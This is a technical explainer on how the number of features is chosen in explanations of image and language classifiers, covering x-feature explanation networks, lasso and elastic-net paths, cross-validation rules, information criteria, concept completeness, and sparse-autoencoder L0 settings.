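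The third part keeps the x-features from duplicating each other. $E_l$ is the list of values that x-feature $l$ takes across the training pictures. For each pair of x-features, the term in brackets is 0 when their lists are at right angles and 1 or −1 when one list is a multiple of the other. The settings $\beta$ and $\eta$ control how much the two extra parts count.

Qi and colleagues called this design a sparse reconstruction autoencoder. Its loss limits how many of the original activations the x-features have to rebuild, whereas what is now called a sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active on a picture.

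The full method's extra parts visibly changed the x-features. In the first version of the paper, a plain network trained only to imitate the score had an average test error of 0.12, slightly lower than the full method's 0.15, but its x-features were largely copies of one another. In one published example with nine x-features, most were very similar and only two were positive. In another with three, the first two were nearly the same and only one was positive.

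### How they arrived at five

Qi and colleagues set $n$ to five because adding more x-features did not improve performance on the bird pictures, and the extra ones received zero weight in the sum that approximates the score. They tuned the method's other settings by cross-validation, testing each setting on held-out training pictures. From the zero weights, they first concluded that a classifier separating one bird from all others "does not depend on many high-level visual features". A later version softened this to "may not depend".

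Neither the paper nor its supplement plots error against the number of x-features. The supplement shows heatmaps from explanation networks with three and with nine x-features but doesn't compare their errors. So it is unclear how much worse three or four would have been, or which of several performance measures stopped improving at five. There is evidence that going above five didn't help, but this doesn't show that classifying a bird requires five.

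The inference also has a more basic problem, which is that the explanation network is nonlinear and can combine the 4,096 activations before they reach the x-features. In principle one x-feature is enough to match the score, as Qi and colleagues pointed out. A sixth x-feature would then add nothing to the imitation, even if the original classifier relied on fifty different visual cues. The rest of the loss spreads the score over several x-features, and the plain network with nine x-features shows how much this matters. The number five therefore depends partly on the loss and its settings, and very different values of $\beta$ and $\eta$ probably wouldn't always give the same number.

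The experiment shows only that, for each of these species, one can write the score almost exactly as a weighted sum of five distinct quantities that also retain some of the layer's other information. Whether those quantities are "high-level visual features" depends on what people see in them.

### How faithful the five features were

Qi and colleagues measured faithfulness by taking the average difference between the imitated and original scores, and by checking whether the label changed when the imitated score replaced the original among the network's 200 scores. On test pictures, the average difference was 0.17 for scores that usually lie between 0 and 50, and 99.99% of the labels stayed the same.

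The 99.99% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the test set for each species had only 8 to 10 pictures of that species and 2,000 of other birds. An explanation network that gave every picture a very low score would keep almost all of those 2,000 labels unchanged and reach about 99.5%. The result is still fairly strong. There were about 60,000 test classifications across 30 species, so 0.01% is about six changed labels. Even if all six were on pictures of the species being explained, about 98% of those pictures would have kept their label.

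The average score difference is harder to defend, because fewer than one test picture in 200 shows the species in question. A five-point error on each of those pictures would add only about 0.02 to the average.

*Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018), from the same group, provides better evidence on this. It reports results for 12 bird species, using 44 to 60 pictures of each. The explanation networks were as accurate as the original classifier for 11 of the species and slightly more accurate for the green jay. The root-mean-square error in their scores was between 0.20 and 0.51. Many of the pictures were probably in the training set, since Qi and colleagues trained on 50 pictures per species and had only about ten left over. Still, the explanation networks do seem to imitate the classifier on pictures of the birds themselves, not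 only on the thousands of pictures of other things.

Two extra tests by Qi and colleagues went less well. On photos of rooms, where the x-features picked out things like beds, computer monitors, or chairs and desks, 94.8% of classifications stayed the same. When they attached explanation networks to convolutional layers, which come earlier in the network, the imitation was much less faithful. They had expected a layer closer to the output to be easier to imitate, since by then the network has already combined much of what it extracts from the pixels. The five-feature result applies to one late layer, and the experiment gives no evidence that five features would be enough in earlier layers.

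### Five mixtures or hundreds of activations

Qi and colleagues also tried to imitate the score without mixing the activations first. They used Lasso, which fits a weighted sum with a sparsity penalty and so selects some of the original 4,096 activations. On birds, 232 selected activations still gave a test error of about 1.0, roughly six times that of five x-features. The supplement gives a fuller comparison for ten categories of room scene at six penalty strengths.

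| Original activations selected (average) | Average test error in the score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.34 |
| 11 | 4.02 |
| 31 | 3.53 |
| 69 | 3.17 |
| 283 | 2.34 |
| 1,782 | 1.31 |

The error falls slowly, without an obvious point where it levels off. The score in this kind of network would seem to depend on well over a thousand of this layer's original activations, but only about five x-features. Each x-feature is a learned mixture that can draw on all 4,096 activations, so five x-features can hold the same information as hundreds of separate activations.

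The comparison is somewhat unfair to Lasso, though. VGG19 has another nonlinear layer between these activations and the class scores, so even a weighted sum of all the activations can't reproduce the scores exactly. An explanation network can imitate the nonlinear steps. Some of the gap therefore comes from Lasso being linear, but it is not clear how much. Wong and colleagues later managed with 20 or 30 activations per class, but they retrained the last layer, where the score is a weighted sum of the activations.

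### What the network needs to see

Another experiment in the paper tested whether the five heatmaps covered everything the classifier needed. Qi and colleagues hid every pixel where the response was below 1% of the heatmap's maximum and ran the classifier on the rest. Accuracy fell from 88.0% on the full pictures to 71.2%. With a single heatmap for the whole class score, it fell to 57.9%.

Hiding areas of the pictures caused part of that drop in itself, because a network trained on ordinary photos may respond strangely to large blank areas. A later version used an algorithm to fill in the hidden areas from their surroundings. Accuracy with the x-feature heatmaps rose to 87.6%, almost the same as on the full pictures, compared with 79.2% for the single heatmap.

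| Pixels kept: at least this share of the maximum response | Accuracy, x-feature heatmaps | Accuracy, single heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87.6% | 79.2% |
| 5% | 84.3% | 67.4% |
| 10% | 77.7% | 54.8% |
| 30% | 41.0% | 18.3% |

The x-features are clearly the more complete explanation at every threshold. But the bright spots that a person would notice first, and name the x-feature after, are not enough for the classifier, which gets fewer than half of the pictures right at the 30% threshold. The label "red forehead" may fairly describe where an x-feature responds most strongly and still leave out much of what the classifier uses.

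### One x-feature can stand for several concepts

The downy woodpecker provides the clearest example of a mixed x-feature. Only males have a red spot on the head. The first x-feature responded to this spot in pictures of males, but to stripes on the head and body in pictures of females. The second x-feature responded to body stripes in both sexes. The first x-feature therefore has at least two meanings, so counting it as one feature makes the total too low.

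*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the Oregon State group's retrospective on this work, explains why the training loss allows one x-feature to merge several visual features. Suppose that three pictures of a species show feature A, three others show feature B, and either feature is enough to identify the bird. One x-feature meaning "A or B" reproduces the score perfectly. It also meets the requirement that x-features differ from each other, since there is no second x-feature for it to duplicate. The group found such merging in many of their experiments. They wanted a loss that would reward each x-feature for representing a single concept, but they knew of no good automatic way to measure this, because what counts as a single concept depends on human judgment.

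Qi and colleagues roughly measured how much of a bird each x-feature covered. The bird photos come with 15 marked body parts, such as the beak and the tail. They calculated how each x-feature's heatmap was spread over these parts, and the exponential of the entropy of that spread came to about seven parts. Reviewers thought this was too many for something presented as a single feature. The group replied that six of the 15 parts are on the head, where even a slightly blurred heatmap covers several at once. Individual activations in the original layer also averaged about seven parts, so by this measure the x-features mixed parts no more than the network already did. For a heatmap of the whole score, the figure was about twelve.

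### From features per class to features per picture

Each species has five x-features available. To count how many of them a single picture needed, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues took the x-features with positive contributions and kept the smallest group that supplied at least 90% of the positive total. This coverage count is like the one De Santis and colleagues use, except that it ignores evidence against the class. In the goldfinch example, golden feathers supply only 81% of the two contributions combined, so the count also includes the red forehead.

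The average over all 691 pictures was 2.2, and the averages for the 12 species ranged from 1.2 for the northern fulmar to 2.9 for the green jay. According to Hamidi-Haines and colleagues, a single x-feature dominated in most cases.

The training method could produce this pattern even if the classifier's decisions were not concentrated in a few features, so the result is weaker evidence of concentration than it looks. An x-feature that nearly copied the class score would dominate every picture of the species, whatever the original classifier relied on. The second and third parts of the loss discourage this but don't rule it out. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing what the dominant x-features respond to.

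The 2018 study mainly aimed to find out whether people could name the x-features. Five annotators looked at the heatmaps for each species and sorted them into groups that made sense to them, such as "eye" or "wing". They saw all the heatmaps for a species together and did not know which x-feature each one came from. They could leave out any they couldn't interpret.

For most species, the annotators left out between 20% and 40% of the heatmaps. They largely agreed on which ones, so this was not just a matter of taste. Some of the omitted heatmaps highlighted the edge of the picture or an unclear patch of background, and others made sense but had too few similar ones to form a group. In most pictures, the annotators had named at least one of the main x-features. But most annotators had named all of them in fewer than half of the pictures, even though there were usually only two or three.

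The names also matched the x-features only loosely. For each x-feature, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues found the most common name and calculated the share of named heatmaps that had it. This share averaged 77% across annotators for the red-winged blackbird but only 37% for the common tern, so a common tern x-feature usually corresponded to several names. The match was better in the other direction, as 59% to 90% of the heatmaps in a named group came from the same x-feature.

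Counting names can therefore give a different answer from counting x-features. The green jay averaged 2.9 main x-features per picture, but one annotator's most common explanation for it had two names, "throat" and "forehead", and covered 65% of the pictures. Either two x-features had the same name or one had none. The same annotator explained 88% of the black-capped vireo pictures with "eye" alone. No single explanation covered more than a quarter of the crested auklet pictures.

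Some of the variation comes from the annotators. When the researchers matched different annotators' groups one to one, 78% of the heatmaps that both annotators had named fell into matching groups. The names were equivalent for only 57% of the matched heatmaps, although in nearly all cases they were either equivalent or one included the other. For example, one annotator used "eye" for heatmaps that another split into "eye", "head" and "head and wing". Neither annotator is wrong, but they will report different numbers of concepts for the same bird.

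All these names also depend on the heatmap method, which the group later found was not always reliable. Such methods tend to highlight strong edges whether or not the classification depends on them, and a bird's eye or wing has many strong edges. This makes the names less certain but doesn't affect the count of 2.2, which comes from the contributions alone. The heatmaps did help non-experts tell similar gulls apart in one of the group's user studies.

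### Pictures with more than one explanation

The 90% rule gives one list per picture. While working on better heatmaps, the group noticed that a single list was incomplete for some pictures. In these, a small patch was enough for the classifier to recognise the object, but removing that patch did not make the classifier less confident, so the rest of the picture was evidently enough too.

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) examined how common this is. The researchers divided each of 5,000 ImageNet pictures into a grid of 49 squares and searched for small groups of squares that alone kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. These groups are sufficient sets whose features are patches of the picture. For about 80% of the pictures, the search found one that covered no more than a fifth of the area. About 30% of the pictures had more than one, even though the sets could share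 at most one square. The search followed only the most promising candidates at each step, so it may have missed some.

The percentages don't carry over to the five-feature result, because the images showed everyday objects, not birds, and a patch is not an x-feature. But they make the woodpecker seem less unusual. If classifiers often have several separate ways to recognise the same thing, it is natural to describe a decision as a set of alternatives, such as "head and wing, or tail and wing". *One Explanation is Not Enough* proposes this form. An x-feature that means "red spot or stripes" combines two alternatives in one term of a sum, so counting the terms will not reveal them.

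## How is the number of features chosen?

Qi and colleagues stopped at five x-features because any extra ones received zero weight. Most researchers now use a more systematic procedure, in which they build a series of models with increasing numbers of features, measure some property of each model, and stop according to a rule. The measurements and rules differ, so two careful researchers can get different numbers of features for the same classifier.

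### The sparsity penalty

The most common procedure starts from a list of features and fits a weighted sum in which large weights are costly. Suppose there are $N$ pictures, with feature values $x_i$ and a target $y_i$, such as a class score. The lasso is the set of weights $\beta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i-\beta_0-x_i^{\top}\beta\big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j| .$$

The objective adds a penalty to the squared prediction error. The penalty is the total size of the weights multiplied by a strength $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. For the last layer of a classifier, a loss suited to class labels replaces the squared error, and each class has its own weights.

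This penalty makes some weights exactly zero. If the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, one can find the lasso solution by taking the weights that fit best without a penalty and moving each towards zero by $\lambda$, stopping at zero. Say the unpenalised weights for goldfinch are 0.60 for the red forehead, 0.50 for the golden feathers and 0.05 for a thistle in the background. With $\lambda=0.1$ they become 0.50, 0.40 and 0, so the thistle drops out. A penalty on the squares of the weights would divide all three by 1.1 and remove none.

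The features need a common scale because the penalty applies to their weights, not to their contributions. A feature with small values needs a large weight to have the same effect, so the penalty would remove it first even if it were as useful as the others. De Santis and colleagues therefore scale every concept to a standard deviation of one before they fit the last layer.

The lasso behaves awkwardly when two features carry nearly the same information. It tends to keep one and drop the other, and a few different training pictures can reverse the choice. The elastic net reduces this problem by mixing the two kinds of penalty:

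$$\lambda\Big(\alpha\sum_j|\beta_j|+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j\beta_j^2\Big).$$

With $\alpha=1$, the elastic net is the lasso. Wong and colleagues explain that with a lower $\alpha$, strongly correlated features tend to enter the model together. If a vocabulary has both "golden feathers" and "yellow plumage", the model may therefore use one feature with the lasso and two with a lower $\alpha$. Classifier researchers usually set $\alpha$ close to 1, often at 0.99.

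Neither formula contains the number of features. That number results from the choice of $\lambda$, and the same setting can produce very different counts. In *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017) used a version of the lasso that caps the total size of each class's weights to find which of a network's internal filters predict its classes. They set the cap to 10 by hand for every dataset, which selected between 28 and 248 filters, depending on the dataset and the layers searched. A higher cap selects more filters, and they found that the additional ones are more specialised and help with unusual examples of a class. They kept the cap low because they wanted a small set that describes typical examples.

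### From an empty model to a full one

Instead of guessing one value of $\lambda$, researchers usually fit a whole series of models, called the regularisation path. It starts from the smallest penalty at which every weight is zero, which for features with an average of zero is

$$\lambda_{\max}=\max_j\frac{1}{N\alpha}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_{ij}\,y_i\Big| .$$

The feature most strongly related to the target determines $\lambda_{\max}$ and is the first to enter the model as the penalty falls. Wong and colleagues lower the penalty in 100 steps to a thousandth of $\lambda_{\max}$, so each penalty is about 7% smaller than the one before. Each fit starts from the previous solution, which saves time because neighbouring models are similar.

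Their solver, GLM-SAGA, made this practical for large networks. It repeats four steps:

1. Take a small batch of pictures and calculate how far each prediction is from its target.
2. Work out which way to change the weights, using stored errors from earlier visits to the same pictures to cancel much of the randomness that comes from seeing only one batch.
3. Change the weights slightly in that direction.
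4. Move every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero, and shrink the remaining weights slightly for the squared part of the penalty.

The fourth step produces the exact zeros. Standard neural-network optimisers have no such step, and they need a long, carefully slowed training run to handle the penalty. The second step would take too much memory if the solver stored a full set of weight changes for every picture. In a linear model, the solver only needs to store one number per picture and class, because multiplying that number by the picture's feature values gives the weight changes.

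GLM-SAGA took 33 minutes on a graphics card to compute the whole path for 50,000 small pictures with 2,048 features each. An established solver took nearly 13 hours on an ordinary processor, although it was faster than GLM-SAGA when there were only 1,000 pictures. GLM-SAGA computed the path for all of ImageNet in about six hours.

The path contains several models, and the researcher still has to pick one. Wong and colleagues take the sparsest model whose validation accuracy is within 5% of the best. The number of features this gives varies from about 20 per class on ImageNet to fewer than ten for classifiers of toxic comments. *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) instead uses the model with the most features that averages no more than five per class, whatever its accuracy. The limit of five is based on human memory.

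Norrenbrock and colleagues also limit the vocabulary to 50 of the network's 2,048 final activations. They select these features with a version of GLM-SAGA that treats all of a feature's weights as one group. Each time a new feature enters, they stop the run, add the feature to a list, and start again, until the list has 50 entries. Then they retrain the network with the sparse last layer fixed, so that the 50 features adapt to it. They therefore set the average of five features per class as a design requirement and trained the network to meet it.

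### Cross-validation step by step

Cross-validation replaces a limit chosen by hand with a test on new data. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the pictures at random into, say, ten equal groups.
2. Set one group aside, and use the other nine to fit a model with one feature, a model with two, and so on.
3. Measure each model's error on the group set aside.
4. Repeat this for every group, which gives ten errors for each number of features.
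5. Average the ten errors, and divide their standard deviation by $\sqrt{10}$ to estimate the standard error of the average.
6. Choose a number by a rule decided in advance, and fit the final model to all the pictures.

With a lasso, one compares penalty strengths rather than numbers of features, because the same penalty may leave five features in one group's model and six in another's.

Any step that uses the labels has to happen inside step 2. A researcher who picks the features that best match the labels across all the pictures before dividing the pictures into groups has already used the held-out pictures and will see errors that are too low. Near-duplicates cause the same problem when they fall on both sides of the split. *ESSI* (2026), a method for finding the sparse-autoencoder features that correspond to a named concept, works with patches cut from images and keeps all the patches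 from one image on the same side.

Suppose that cross-validation gives these errors for the goldfinch score, each with a standard error of 0.02. The numbers are invented.

| Features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out error | 2.10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Six and seven features tie for the lowest error, so a researcher who wants the best predictions would choose six, the smaller of the two. The one-standard-error rule selects the smallest model whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. The limit here is 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20, and the smallest model that meets it has five features. Someone who plots the errors and looks for the "elbow", where the curve stops falling steeply, would probably choose four.

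The elbow is the least reliable of these rules. One common formula draws a straight line between the first and last points on the plot and picks the number of features whose error is furthest below that line. This gives three features if the plot runs from one to eight, but four if it starts at two.

The one-standard-error rule has a clearer justification, since it ignores differences that could easily be due to chance. But its answer depends on how many pictures the researcher has, even when the classifier is the same. If the average errors stayed the same, sixteen times as many pictures would reduce the standard error to about 0.005 and the limit to 0.185, and the rule would select six features. With a sixteenth as many pictures, the standard error would be about 0.08, and four features would be enough. The rule is also rather conservative. Every model is tested on the same pictures, so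 their errors tend to rise and fall together, and the difference between five and six features is often clearer than the two separate standard errors suggest.

### True labels or the model's own output

Before measuring error, the researcher has to decide what the features should predict. Predicting the true labels shows how many features the task needs. To find how many it takes to imitate the classifier, the researcher uses the features to predict the classifier's output instead, including its mistakes.

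Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, tried both. They extracted concepts from a bird classifier and trained decision trees on them, once with the true species as the target and once with the classifier's predictions. For the second kind they measured fidelity, the share of pictures on which the tree $\hat M$ and the classifier $M$ agree:

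$$\mathrm{Fid}=\frac{\#\{x\in X: M(x)=\hat M(x)\}}{\#X}.$$

In tests with 5 to 30 concepts, in steps of five, neither accuracy nor fidelity improved much beyond 15. The two curves were likely to be similar, because accuracy is measured against the true labels and fidelity against the classifier's predictions, and these matched on 97.75% of the pictures. For a classifier that is right three times out of four, they would differ on a quarter of the pictures.

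In that case the choice of target can raise or lower the number of features. If the classifier relies on a background cue that doesn't help predict the true labels, a model fitted to the labels will leave it out. Wrong or ambiguous labels also add noise that hides small improvements, so they tend to favour short lists. A classifier's output doesn't have this noise, because the same picture always gets the same score. With enough pictures, any feature that affects the score even slightly will lower the error, so the best number of features keeps growing as pictures are added.

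The number of features also depends on whether the output is a label or a score. In the earlier goldfinch example, two features were enough to keep the label, but reproducing the score of 10.0 exactly would take all five. A researcher who cross-validates on scores will therefore tend to keep more features than one who cross-validates on labels.

### Why the best predictor has too many features

If the aim is to find out which features matter, the model with the lowest cross-validated error tends to have too many features. Leaving out a useful feature raises the error a lot, as the results for one and two features show, but adding a useless one barely raises it, because with plenty of data its weight will be close to zero. The error curve is therefore steep on the left and nearly flat on the right, and small random differences determine where on the flat part the minimum falls.

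The lasso adds a further reason, which does not go away with more data. The penalty that removes useless features also shrinks the useful ones. Suppose that five uncorrelated features have true weights of 1.0, and that a long list of useless ones have unpenalised weights of up to 0.2 by chance. A penalty of 0.2 removes every useless feature, but it also reduces the five real weights to 0.8. Each of these adds $0.2^2=0.04$ to the squared error, or 0.20 in total. A penalty of 0.1 leaves the real weights at 0.9, which adds only 0.05. If ten useless features remain in the model with weights of at most 0.1, they add at most 0.10. The model with fifteen features then has an added error of at most 0.15, so it predicts better than the model with the right five.

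One remedy is to select the features with the lasso and then refit their weights without a penalty. The one-standard-error rule also helps, although it makes the model smaller without testing whether any particular feature belongs in it.

Information criteria put an explicit price on each feature. They need no held-out data, because they start from the fit to the training data and add a charge for every weight. If $L$ is the likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed data under the fitted model, $k$ the number of non-zero weights and $n$ the number of pictures, the two best-known criteria are

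$$\mathrm{AIC}=-2\ln L+2k,\qquad \mathrm{BIC}=-2\ln L+k\ln n,$$

and the researcher chooses the model with the lowest value. Suppose that a sixth feature raises $\ln L$ by 2 on 1,000 pictures. The first term falls by 4. AIC charges 2 for the feature, so it stays. BIC charges $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$, so it goes.

AIC estimates how well the model will predict new data, so like cross-validation it tends to keep too many features. BIC will find the right set, given enough data, if one of the candidate models is exactly right, which is doubtful for an explanation of a neural network. If thousands of activations each contribute a little to the score, no short list is exactly right, and BIC will select longer lists as the number of pictures grows. Both criteria also treat the remaining errors as random noise, but when the target is the classifier's own output, those errors are the parts of the calculation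 that the features miss.

Stability selection tests whether the same features turn up again on different data. One draws a random half of the pictures, runs the lasso, notes which features it selects, and repeats this perhaps 100 times. The final list contains the features selected in at least a set share of the runs, such as 90%. Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann, the statisticians who proposed the method, proved that under certain assumptions the expected number of useless features on the list is at most

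$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p},$$

where $p$ is the size of the vocabulary, $q$ the average number of features selected per run and $\pi$ the required share. With a vocabulary of 300, ten features per run and a share of 90%, the limit is about 0.4.

This comes closer to what most people want from an explanation, but it can make the list too short. If "golden feathers" and "yellow plumage" are interchangeable, each may appear in about half of the runs. Neither reaches 90%, so the list omits both, even though every run needed one of them.

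### How complete is a set of concepts?

The lasso assumes that the score is a weighted sum of the features. For concepts from an earlier layer of a network this usually isn't true, since later layers combine them in more complicated ways. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore feed the concepts back into the network. They measure how strongly each concept is present in each part of the input and train a small network $g$ to turn those values back into activations. The rest of the original classifier, $h$, then produces a label from them. The completeness score is

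$$\eta=\frac{\sup_g P\big[y=\arg\max_{y'}h_{y'}(g(v(x)))\big]-a_r}{P\big[y=\arg\max_{y'}f_{y'}(x)\big]-a_r},$$

where $v(x)$ holds the concept values, $f$ is the full classifier, $y$ is the true label and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The symbol $\sup_g$ stands for the best result that any $g$ can achieve. A score of 0 means that the concepts are no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that they are enough to match the classifier's accuracy.

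To choose the number of concepts, one calculates the score for one concept, then two, and so on, until the score is high enough or stops rising. For a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, four concepts reached 0.97. The network was right 90% of the time and guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a score of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. Each candidate set needs its own $g$, and *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) points out that training it can take a long time.

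The four concepts supply more than four numbers, because the calculation uses a separate value for each concept in every part of the input, which in this case was every stretch of ten words. For a picture divided into 49 patches, four concepts would supply 196 numbers, and $g$ could combine them in any way it had learned. The score also compares accuracy on the true labels, so a set of concepts could score 1 even if the predictions based on it contained different mistakes from the original classifier's.

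The completeness curve can also be misleading. Yeh and colleagues describe a classifier with $m$ yes-or-no concepts, each present half the time, that answers "yes" when an odd number of them are present. Someone who knows all but one can still only guess, so completeness stays at 0 until the last concept is added, then jumps to 1. A researcher who added concepts only until the next one made no difference would stop at once and conclude that the concepts were irrelevant.

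For the same reason, the rise in the curve at each step depends on which concepts came earlier. Yeh and colleagues therefore average each concept's effect on completeness over all possible orders, using the Shapley value from game theory. This ranks the concepts fairly but doesn't determine how many to include. For a classifier of 50 kinds of animal, they set the number at 70 themselves and then removed near-duplicates, which left 53.

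*ESSI* uses a similar threshold to answer a smaller question, how many autoencoder features it takes to recognise one concept. It ranks the features and finds the smallest number of top features, up to 64, with which a simple classifier reaches 95% of the accuracy of one trained on every feature. It uses a binary search, which requires training about six or seven classifiers instead of 64 but assumes that accuracy never falls as features are added. Unlike completeness, this rule doesn't correct for guessing. If the classifier trained on every feature is right 55% of the time on an even split, the target is only 52%, which almost any feature could reach.

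### When a different number means different features

Extracting more concepts can change the ones already found, which doesn't happen with a fixed vocabulary. In non-negative matrix factorisation, adding a sixth component generally changes the first five, as *Uncovering Latent Patterns in Program-Associated Library Attendance through Background Adjustment* (2026) explains, whereas in principal component analysis the first five stay the same. For example, a bird classifier might have a "head" concept when five are extracted, but "beak" and "forehead" in its place when six are. The number of concepts can therefore affect which description of the network we get, as well as how long it is.

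The factorisation approximates a table of activations $A$ as the product $UV$. Each row of $A$ represents a picture or patch, each row of $V$ is a concept, and $U$ records how much of each concept every picture or patch contains. The number of concepts is the rank of the factorisation. Adding concepts almost always improves the approximation, so their number cannot be chosen from the error on the data used for fitting.

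Holding out whole pictures does not fully solve this. To reconstruct a new picture, one first has to find its row of $U$, and this uses the same activations that the test is supposed to predict. The error can keep falling even when the extra concepts describe only noise. A stricter test hides single entries of the table:

1. Choose, say, 10% of the entries at random and hide them.
2. Fit $U$ and $V$ to the remaining 90%.
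3. Use $UV$ to predict the hidden entries, and measure the error.
4. Repeat for each rank, with several random choices of hidden entries.

Hiding scattered entries leaves every picture and every activation with some visible entries, and the fit uses only those. Predictions of the hidden entries get worse when extra concepts start to capture noise. But neighbouring patches of a picture have similar activations, so scattered entries are too easy to predict. Hiding whole blocks is a better test.

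The library study tried ranks from two to seven on 92 events and chose three. It held out one year of events at a time, measured how well the patterns from the other years reconstructed that year, and checked whether the patterns stayed the same without it. The stability check partly makes up for the weakness of holding out whole rows, since a pattern that depends on a single year is unlikely to pass it.

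Many researchers choose the rank by its effect on the classifier's output, because better reconstruction doesn't always give a better explanation. Fel and colleagues note that non-negative factorisation gives particularly interpretable concepts, although it reconstructs activations less well than principal component analysis. A concept such as the grass behind the St Bernard may also improve the reconstruction without affecting the decision.

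Bhusal and colleagues did this for ranks from 5 to 50. They added and removed concepts in order of importance and measured how the classifier responded. On ImageNet and another collection of everyday photos, the results improved sharply up to 25 concepts and then levelled off. The Gini index also rose with the rank, which they took to mean that the activations had become more selective. But the Gini index can rise just because a list is longer, so this is weak evidence that the explanation became more concentrated.

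Mutahar and Miller's curves levelled off at 15, not 25. Their test used a different network and only 4 to 14 bird species at a time, so there is no reason to expect the same number.

*ConSim* (2025) judges concepts by how well they help a language model predict a classifier's output. It tried between 3 and 500 concepts and used small validation sets to choose the best number for each dataset and extraction method. That number was often very high. The paper attributes this to showing the language model only the most important concepts, so a larger set did not make the explanation longer. A researcher can therefore choose the total number of concepts separately from the number shown in an explanation.

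### How many features should a sparse autoencoder use?

A sparse autoencoder also involves two numbers, the size of its vocabulary and the average number of features active on each input, which researchers call L0. De Santis and colleagues trim the vocabulary after training. They remove the features that are active on the fewest pictures, and check the "recovered loss" to see how much this affects the classifier:

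$$1-\frac{\mathcal L(\hat a)-\mathcal L(a)}{\mathcal L(0)-\mathcal L(a)} .$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the classifier's loss with the original activations $a$, the reconstructed activations $\hat a$, or all activations set to zero. If these losses are 1.0, 1.3 and 7.0, the recovered loss is 0.95. They remove as many rare features as they can without lowering the recovered loss by more than about 1%.

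There are two main ways to control L0. One is a penalty like the lasso's, which also shrinks every active feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that the reported activations therefore understate how strongly a feature is present. The other is a TopK autoencoder, which keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher sets L0 directly. A very small $k$ makes training harder. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that autoencoders with a lower $k$ took much longer to eliminate "dead" features, which are never active, and that some never brought their whole vocabulary into use.

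For years, researchers treated L0 mainly as a trade-off, in which fewer active features gave a simpler description but a somewhat worse reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Sparse but Wrong* that a wrong L0 also changes what the features mean. They created artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained autoencoders with L0 set to 5, 11 and 18. Only the autoencoder with L0 set to 11 recovered all the true features. At 18, many features were still correct, but at 5 every feature was a mixture of true ones.

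The mixing comes from correlations. Suppose red foreheads and golden feathers often occur together, and the autoencoder may use only one feature on a picture that shows both. A feature that combines golden feathers with a little red forehead will give a better reconstruction than either feature alone. When two things rarely occur together, the feature for one includes a negative amount of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a feature for French poetry could end up containing some "negative Harry Potter".

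The wrong features can give a lower reconstruction error than the true ones. With five features active at a time (L0 = 5), the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, an autoencoder moves away from the true features during training even if it starts with them. Starting with a high L0 and lowering it to the correct value worked well, but an autoencoder that started with too low an L0 never fully recovered.

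To find the right setting without knowing the true features, they calculated the average similarity between the directions of each pair of learned features. Mixtures overlap more than pure features, and in the artificial data the similarity was lowest at exactly 11. They then trained autoencoders on two small language models. Similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and features from autoencoders with an L0 near 200 also performed best on more than 100 classification tasks. Many publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so their features may well be mixtures.

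The method is better at ruling out low settings than at finding an exact number. For one of the language models, similarity stayed almost flat over a wide range of settings. There may not be a single right number, because at an L0 of 750 some features seemed to be active too often and others too rarely. The figure of 200 applies to single words or word fragments in a language model, and the right setting for an image classifier could be quite different.

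Still, the result suggests that setting $k$ to five to get a short explanation is risky, because each of the five active features may combine several concepts, like the woodpecker x-feature that responded to both a red spot and stripes. It would be safer to let the autoencoder use as many features as it needs, and then count how many of them matter to the decision.

The best setting can also depend on the purpose. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses autoencoder features of texts to correct estimates of cause and effect, and compares 8, 16, 32 and 64 active features. Fewer features generally gave more accurate estimates, but more features made the stated margins of error more trustworthy. The paper recommends choosing the number according to which of these matters more.

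### A different number for each picture

A fixed $k$ gives a bird against a clear sky as many features as a crowded street. Several newer autoencoders adjust the number to the input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) calculates a complexity score $c$ for each text from a language model's activations and turns it into a number of features with an S-shaped curve:

$$k=k_{\min}+\frac{k_{\max}-k_{\min}}{1+\exp\!\Big(-s\Big(\dfrac{c-c_{\min}}{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}-0.5\Big)\Big)} .$$

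A text halfway up the complexity scale gets a number halfway between the two limits, and $s$ controls how steeply the number rises around that point. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to estimate the number. The network assigns few features to a picture of a flying eagle and more to one of a happy man in sunglasses showing his lobsters. In both cases, the number reflects how much there is to describe, but a cluttered picture may still be easy to classify from one or two features.

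Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) select concepts for the classification itself in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, the published version of their earlier work. As before, they count every concept that can affect any class score. Across three image collections, the earlier bottleneck models they tested used between 63% and 100% of their vocabularies on an average picture, typically about 90%, even though the weights for each class were sparse.

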